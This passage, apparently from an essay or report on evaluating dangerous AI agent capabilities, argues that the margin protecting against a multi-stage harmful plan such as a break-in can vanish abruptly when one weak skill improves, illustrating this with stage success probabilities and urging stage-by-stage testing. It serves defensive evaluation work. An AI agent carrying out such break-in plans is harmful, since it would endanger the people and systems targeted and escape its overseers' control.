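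The margin will probably disappear task by task, and sooner for a break-in than for a plan that needs judgement or work through graphical interfaces. The change could still be abrupt for a plan that combines several skills. Suppose a plan has five stages, and an agent has a 95% chance of getting through each of the first four but only a 10% chance at the last. It completes the whole plan about 8% of the time. If a new model raises the last figure to 80%, the plan succeeds about 65% of the time. Developers who tested only the complete plan would have little warning of this jump, but by testing each stage they could learn that a single missing skill provided nearly all of the protection.
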